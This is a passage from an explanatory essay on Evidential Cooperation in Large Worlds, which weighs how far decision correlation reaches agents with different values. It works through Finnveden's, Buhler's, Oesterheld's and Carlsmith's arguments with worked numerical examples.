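Lukas Gloor had earlier considered how such a compromise would work in practice, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. Since people can't calculate the ideal compromise utility function, he suggests thinking in terms of simpler rules for cooperating, which he calls heuristics. He holds that asymmetries between the participants complicate ECL but don't make it unworkable, though he also thinks it reasonable to question whether humans can get the details right enough to gain anything.

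Influence itself can be asymmetric, a topic Lukas Finnveden and others have worked on. In another of the FAQ's examples, Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. The FAQ tentatively concludes that Alice should benefit Charlie. Described abstractly, she would be following the rule "benefit whoever influences me", which is evidence that Bob follows it too and therefore benefits her. If she instead benefits Bob, the person she influences, she should expect Bob to do the same and benefit Charlie.

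However, not every abstract description of a decision can count, because almost any two choices look alike if they are described vaguely enough. Even Dennis, who wanted everyone to cooperate except himself, could describe his policy in terms that apply to everyone. Oesterheld's rule about reasons limits which descriptions count. If an agent makes the commitment because of the general argument for ECL, her choice is evidence about others who are considering that argument. If she makes it because her own sacrifices happen to be small, her choice is evidence mainly about agents whose sacrifices would also be small.

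A commenter under the FAQ called these assumptions "a huge crux" for how common and how relevant to us ECL is, and wondered why supporters hadn't emphasised them more. The commenter found them somewhat plausible and counted them in ECL's favour overall, but remained unconvinced. Sincerely intending to help other values is different from making your future self do it. Suppose you form the intention today and later face a concrete opportunity to do something much better for many other values than for your own. You will know then that you haven't become an agent who automatically maximises the compromise, so if you take the opportunity, you will be making a decision in that concrete situation. Your choice will be evidence about others who face similar concrete choices, but little evidence about who made the abstract commitment.

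People have cruder ways to bind themselves, such as spending time in communities with different values until they adopt some of those values. The commenter was wary of changing one's values irreversibly because of such a complicated argument. An idealised agent could make a commitment that would lapse if the argument turned out to be confused, but people can't. The more specific the method, the more unusual the choice to use it, so the third assumption fails again.

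These objections apply most strongly to humans, who are bad at binding themselves. A fully updateless agent would escape the first one, because when the concrete opportunity arrived she would ask which policy she should have adopted beforehand, and her answer to the abstract question would determine what she did. An agent that could reliably rewrite its own goals would escape it too. For people who are neither, the abstract commitment is more like a resolution they may not keep, and making it is evidence that others make resolutions they may not keep either. The FAQ acknowledges a similar problem with efforts to build AI systems that practise ECL, since a civilisation that makes only a superficial effort has evidence that civilisations like it do the same.

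Even if the commitment works, it may not correlate the decisions of everyone who makes it. If agents have influence only within separate clusters, as the FAQ allows, the agents in two clusters could all make the same commitment, for what they would describe as the same reason, and neither cluster would gain anything by helping the other. An agent would then have to work out which agents practise ECL and which of those resemble her closely enough in how they decide and what they know. The FAQ recommends leaving most of this to the future and, for now, favouring acts that benefit a broad range of values with little loss to one's own, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality. The hope is that the values within a cluster will be roughly representative of a much larger population, which would make them easier to guess. But that depends on whether the similarities that put agents in the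 same cluster also give them the same values.

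## Whether correlation reaches agents with different values

If the similarities that make two agents decide alike also give them the same values, an agent who practises ECL mostly influences agents she has nothing to trade with. This is the most serious form of the insufficient-correlation objection, because a larger world multiplies her losses along with her gains.

Suppose there are two value systems, each with *N* adherents, where *N* is very large. Every agent can forgo 1 unit for her own values to produce 3 units for the other group's. If Alice cooperates, she should expect her values to lose Δ(same) × *N* × 1 through her own group and to gain Δ(different) × *N* × 3 through the other. Her own unit is too small to matter and *N* cancels, so she should cooperate when

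Δ(different) / Δ(same) > 1/3.

The figures below are invented, with *N* set at one billion.

| Δ(same) | Δ(different) | Ratio | Benefit per unit forgone | Alice's values lose | Alice's values gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 1/30 | 3 | 300 million | 30 million |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1/2 | 3 | 20 million | 30 million |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 1/30 | 100 | 300 million | 1 billion |

Alice has the same influence on the other group in every row. She should defect in the first row because she has far more influence on her own group there than in the second. The third row shows that a low ratio of influence on the other group to influence on her own doesn't rule out every trade. When help gives the recipient a hundred times what the helper gives up, a ratio above 1 per cent is enough.

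Exact copies of Alice can affect whether she should cooperate, although the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* remarks in passing that influence over exact copies is irrelevant to action because they share one's values. Alice has nothing to gain from trading with a copy, but her copies give up units when she does, which adds to her values' losses. If one in fifty members of her group in the second row is an exact copy, with a Δ of 1, and the rest stay at 0.02, her average Δ(same) rises to about 0.04. Her values then lose about 40 million units to gain 30 million, so she should defect.

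The remark matters little if exact copies are a tiny fraction of the agents who share her values. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden assumes something like this when he says that most of his influence comes from weak evidence about a great many agents, not from strong evidence about the few in exactly his position. But near-copies may be much more common, and they add to the loss in the same way.

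### Deals between unlike groups

Alice's two groups are symmetric. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when a deal is possible between groups that are not. In his example, Alice wants paperclips, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples, and can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she forgoes, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he forgoes. Each has a Δ of 0.1 on the other.

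If they were the only two agents, they couldn't make a deal. Alice would want more than ten paperclips for the one she gave up, and Bob would give up at most 0.6 of a staple for a one in ten chance of six. Finnveden then adds a huge number of agents like each of them, and gives each agent a Δ of 0.2 on members of her own group. Alice's own paperclip is now a negligible part of what her group gives up. For every paperclip that someone like her forgoes, she needs someone like Bob to make more than two, and Bob is willing to make as many as three, so they can agree on any number in between.

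Large numbers do help here, by replacing the certain loss of what the chooser gives up with the much less certain losses of agents like her. The general condition is that four numbers multiply to more than 1: each group's ratio of influence on the other group to influence on itself, and the amount that each group's sacrifice yields for the other. In this case,

0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5.

In Alice's original game both ratios are equal and both yields are 3, so the condition reduces to a ratio above 1/3.

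The relative sizes of the groups affect only the terms. If there were twice as many staple-makers as paperclip-makers, each staple-maker would have to make 1 to 1.5 paperclips instead of 2 to 3. However, both sides have to agree about the sizes, and Finnveden points out that each agent may reasonably take her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common. If each group believed it was twice as numerous as the other, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.375 and no terms would suit both.

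Doubt about whether the other agent exists has a similar effect. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem and finds in several toy examples that the gains from trade shrink as agents become less confident that the other exists. He also shows that a standard compromise, the Nash bargaining solution, is a "dependency equilibrium", a pattern of correlated choices in which each agent's action has the best expected outcome given that she takes it. Some pattern of correlation would therefore sustain the bargain, but someone who raises the insufficient-correlation objection can accept this and still doubt that real agents correlate in that way.

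### Reasoning that depends on values

The earlier model, in which agents follow a common line of reasoning a tenth of the time and so have a Δ of 0.01, also shows what determines the ratio. Suppose that each agent follows a line of reasoning peculiar to people with her values another tenth of the time, and otherwise still decides on a whim. Two agents with different values still have a Δ of 0.01, but two with the same values can match through either line of reasoning, so their Δ is 0.02. These are the figures in the second row of Alice's table. To get the first row, agents would have to follow the reasoning peculiar to their values about 54 per cent of the time.

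The whims lower both Δs but don't change the ratio. If moods and accidents made everyone half as likely to follow either line of reasoning, both Δs would fall to a quarter of their size and the ratio would stay at one half. The fragility that Buhler emphasises therefore does not by itself threaten ECL, but it would if correlations between agents with different values were more fragile than those between agents who share values.

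In a section of the 2017 paper, Oesterheld claims that instrumental rationality is independent of values, and so expects correlation to extend to agents with different values. Skill in pursuing goals doesn't determine which goals to pursue, so agents who want very different things can make decisions in the same way. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who defends cooperating with one's copy, gives a clear example. The authorities alter his copy's values while making it, so that he wants flourishing utopias and the copy wants paperclips. He thinks he should still cooperate if their choices remain correlated enough and cooperation is valuable enough.

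This kind of independence rules out one way for ECL to fail, in which everyone with the right decision theory ends up with the same values and has nobody to trade with. But it only concerns which combinations of values and reasoning are possible, and the ratio depends on which combinations are common. For example, people of any religion can learn any language, but the language a stranger speaks is still often good evidence of their religion.

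Finnveden argues more directly from the content of the reasoning. He considers people who think the far future matters most, some of whom focus on making it good and others on preventing suffering. The argument for ECL is nearly the same for both groups, so your response to it should be about equally good evidence of how people in each group respond. Both groups also include actual people who think about ECL in similar ways.

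Finnveden then gives a reason to doubt this. People learn how others respond to the argument for ECL mostly by observing what others decide. Once someone has taken that evidence into account, her own decision may mainly be evidence about people who are especially similar to her, and sharing her values may be an important part of being similar. Finnveden ends up quite uncertain, but averaging over the possibilities, he thinks his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and that he should therefore care at least 10 per cent as much about their values as about his own. At exactly 10 per cent, Alice should refuse to trade at three to one and accept anything better than ten to one.

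He also expects the product of the two groups' ratios to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't worked out the exact conditions. One ratio can exceed 1 if, for example, an evolved creature who favours EDT thinks that few evolved creatures use it but many AI systems do. She might then think she has more influence on the average AI than on the average evolved creature. But the AI systems would also think that few evolved creatures use EDT, which would lower their ratio. If both groups use the same probabilities and the members of each group are interchangeable, the product is the square of the correlation coefficient between the two groups' rates of cooperation, so it can't exceed 1.

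### The argument from common origin

Buhler gives a reason to expect a low ratio. He argues that when two agents' decisions correlate, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or mental architecture. They could also have come to decide alike independently, but he thinks this is rare because they would have to process evidence similarly and have seen compatible evidence. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave the same usually have a common ancestor, although evolution sometimes produces the same form twice. Since genes and experiences also shape what agents value, agents whose decisions correlate with Alice's probably have values unusually close to hers.

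Buhler supports the first step with an example that compares two opponents. After lunch, Alice plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self, and another against a randomly chosen superrational agent from somewhere in the multiverse who has no common origin with her. Buhler expects us to be very confident that her earlier self is more likely than the other agent to match her decision.

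That seems right, but it compares the closest match available with a complete stranger, whereas the ratio compares two averages. Most distant agents who share Alice's values may not share her history. If she wants less suffering, for example, minds with many different histories may want the same, and on average they may correlate with her hardly more than anyone else does. Buhler's argument is much stronger if she values something that only a history very like ours would lead anyone to value, because then nearly everyone who shares her values closely resembles her.

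One person can hold both kinds of value. Finnveden imagines someone whose conception of suffering is shared by ten times as many agents across the universe as her conception of a good future, but the agents in the larger group correlate with her half as much on average. She has five times as much influence through that group, so ECL increases the value of reducing suffering fivefold relative to her other aim.

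A common origin doesn't guarantee common values. Humans share most of their genes and much of their experience but still disagree about what the future should contain. Finnveden observes that if some humans hold a set of values, then minds very similar to ours can come to hold them, which strengthens the case that our decisions correlate with those of distant agents who share those values. The best trading partners may be agents who resemble us in almost everything except their values. Finnveden expects less from aliens, and would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random alien values more than half the weight of our own. He is even less confident about distant AI systems, whose minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

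Buhler considers a similar fallback, in which Alice ignores the correlated agents who share her values and assumes that the rest are typical of superrational agents in general. He replies that even these agents must have acquired their values by one of the few routes that also lead to deciding as Alice does, so they are unlikely to be typical. She could try to trace those routes and predict the resulting values, but he thinks the simulations would need to be so accurate that they would probably use more resources than she could gain by trading. Buhler concludes that she would do better to pursue her own values than to risk being a "sucker".

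This objection is separate from the ratio, since Alice might correlate with many agents who have different values and still not know what they want. It is weakest when she can already identify those values, as with Finnveden's two groups of people concerned about the far future.

DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is also sceptical that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. As part of his case, he sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If the difference is a factor of ten, trades that return more than ten to one are still worthwhile, but if it is a factor of a thousand, very few worthwhile trades may be left.

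### Betting on wider correlation

Someone unsure how far correlation reaches might act as if their decisions correlate with those of agents who aren't exact copies of them, because the stakes are higher if that is true. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines this as one of three wagers for the view that ECL should affect what people do. The wager for EDT from MacAskill and colleagues also relies on the stakes being higher if its hypothesis is true.

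A commenter on Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* objected that agents can strongly share your values even if they differ from you in other ways, as Treutlein notes. Betting that you correlate with these agents gives you no reason to do anything but pursue those values.

Whether the wager works depends on how Alice's decision correlates with others' if the second row of her table is wrong. Suppose she gives a 1 per cent chance to that row, where cooperating gains her values a net 10 million units. If she otherwise correlates only with a thousand exact copies of herself, cooperating would lose her values about a thousand units. Her expected gain of 100,000 units then outweighs her expected loss of 990, so she should cooperate. But if the alternative is the first row, where she correlates strongly with a billion agents who share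 her values, cooperating would lose a net 270 million units. She should then cooperate only if she is more than 96 per cent confident in the second row.

The wager has a more limited use when Alice is uncertain only about Δ(different). Suppose she knows that Δ(same) is 0.30, and thinks Δ(different) has a 10 per cent chance of also being 0.30 and a 90 per cent chance of being zero. Her expected Δ(different) is then 0.03. Her decision depends on the ratio of this to Δ(same), which is 10 per cent. A small chance of wide correlation therefore counts in proportion to its probability, however large the population.

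### How much proponents expect to gain

Some work aims to make AI systems that lack the values their makers intended behave better towards distant civilisations, for example by ensuring that they aren't spiteful or unwilling to compromise. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as important as it would otherwise be. His estimate is of how much more we should care about benefiting those civilisations once we take ECL into account. As the FAQ points out, it doesn't measure the work's total value or compare the work with giving AI systems the intended values in the first place.

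His calculation starts from how much we would care about a random civilisation's values anyway, because they overlap with ours. He gives a one-third chance that his own values will turn out to be fairly simple and appeal to a third of the relevant civilisations. Otherwise they are complex, and he would value benefits to other civilisations at 10 per cent of benefits to his own. The average overlap, *f*, comes to about 18 per cent. He then guesses, while feeling "pretty clueless", that we correlate a third as strongly with civilisations that don't share our values as with those that do. If *r* is that ratio, ECL multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilisation by

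1 + *r*(1 − *f*)/*f*,

which is about 2.5.

The result is sensitive to both guesses. With a ratio of 1/30, the multiplier would be only about 1.15. Even with a ratio of 1, it would be about 5.6, so the top of Finnveden's range requires us to care less about alien values to begin with. He calls his numbers terrible, but suspects he would end up in this range after much more thought. He leaves out civilisations controlled by AI systems with unintended values, and thinks including them would at most double the result.

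Oesterheld estimated how much his own values gain from all his cooperation. According to the FAQ, which reports the estimate from a conversation, he would be indifferent between two universes. In one, everyone in a similar decision situation acts on ECL. In the other, none of them do, but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times the resources. This comparison accounts for the losses of agents who share his values, because they all receive the extra resources. By comparison, if each agent in Alice's game had only the single unit, she would value a universe where everyone cooperated as much as one where nobody did but her own group had three times the resources. The FAQ gives no calculation for Oesterheld's range.

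The FAQ also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who guessed that learning all the answers relevant to ECL would be worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as learning all the answers relevant to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended values. He based this on guesses that building the kind of AI that ECL recommends would be 20 per cent as good as alignment and 20 per cent as tractable. He later said that both 20 per cent figures seemed too low.

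Carlsmith is much warier of acting on such reasoning, although he accepts that your choice can in a sense control what a distant copy does. He strongly suspects that multiverse-wide efforts based on our present understanding will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them turns out to be right. He has in mind what Nick Bostrom calls a ladder of deliberation, on which an act looks good, then bad, then good again as one thinks further, with no clear end. He advises being careful and generally avoiding things that look stupid by ordinary standards.

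Some of what proponents recommend would meet that standard. Finnveden suggests that people who want to create a good future and people who want to prevent suffering should help each other when this takes little sacrifice, choose their work partly by what they are best at, and avoid advancing their own values in ways that considerably set back the other group's. They could do most of this for ordinary reasons as well. Carlsmith's caution applies more strongly to large sacrifices for values that nobody on Earth holds, where the whole return depends on an estimate of the ratio.
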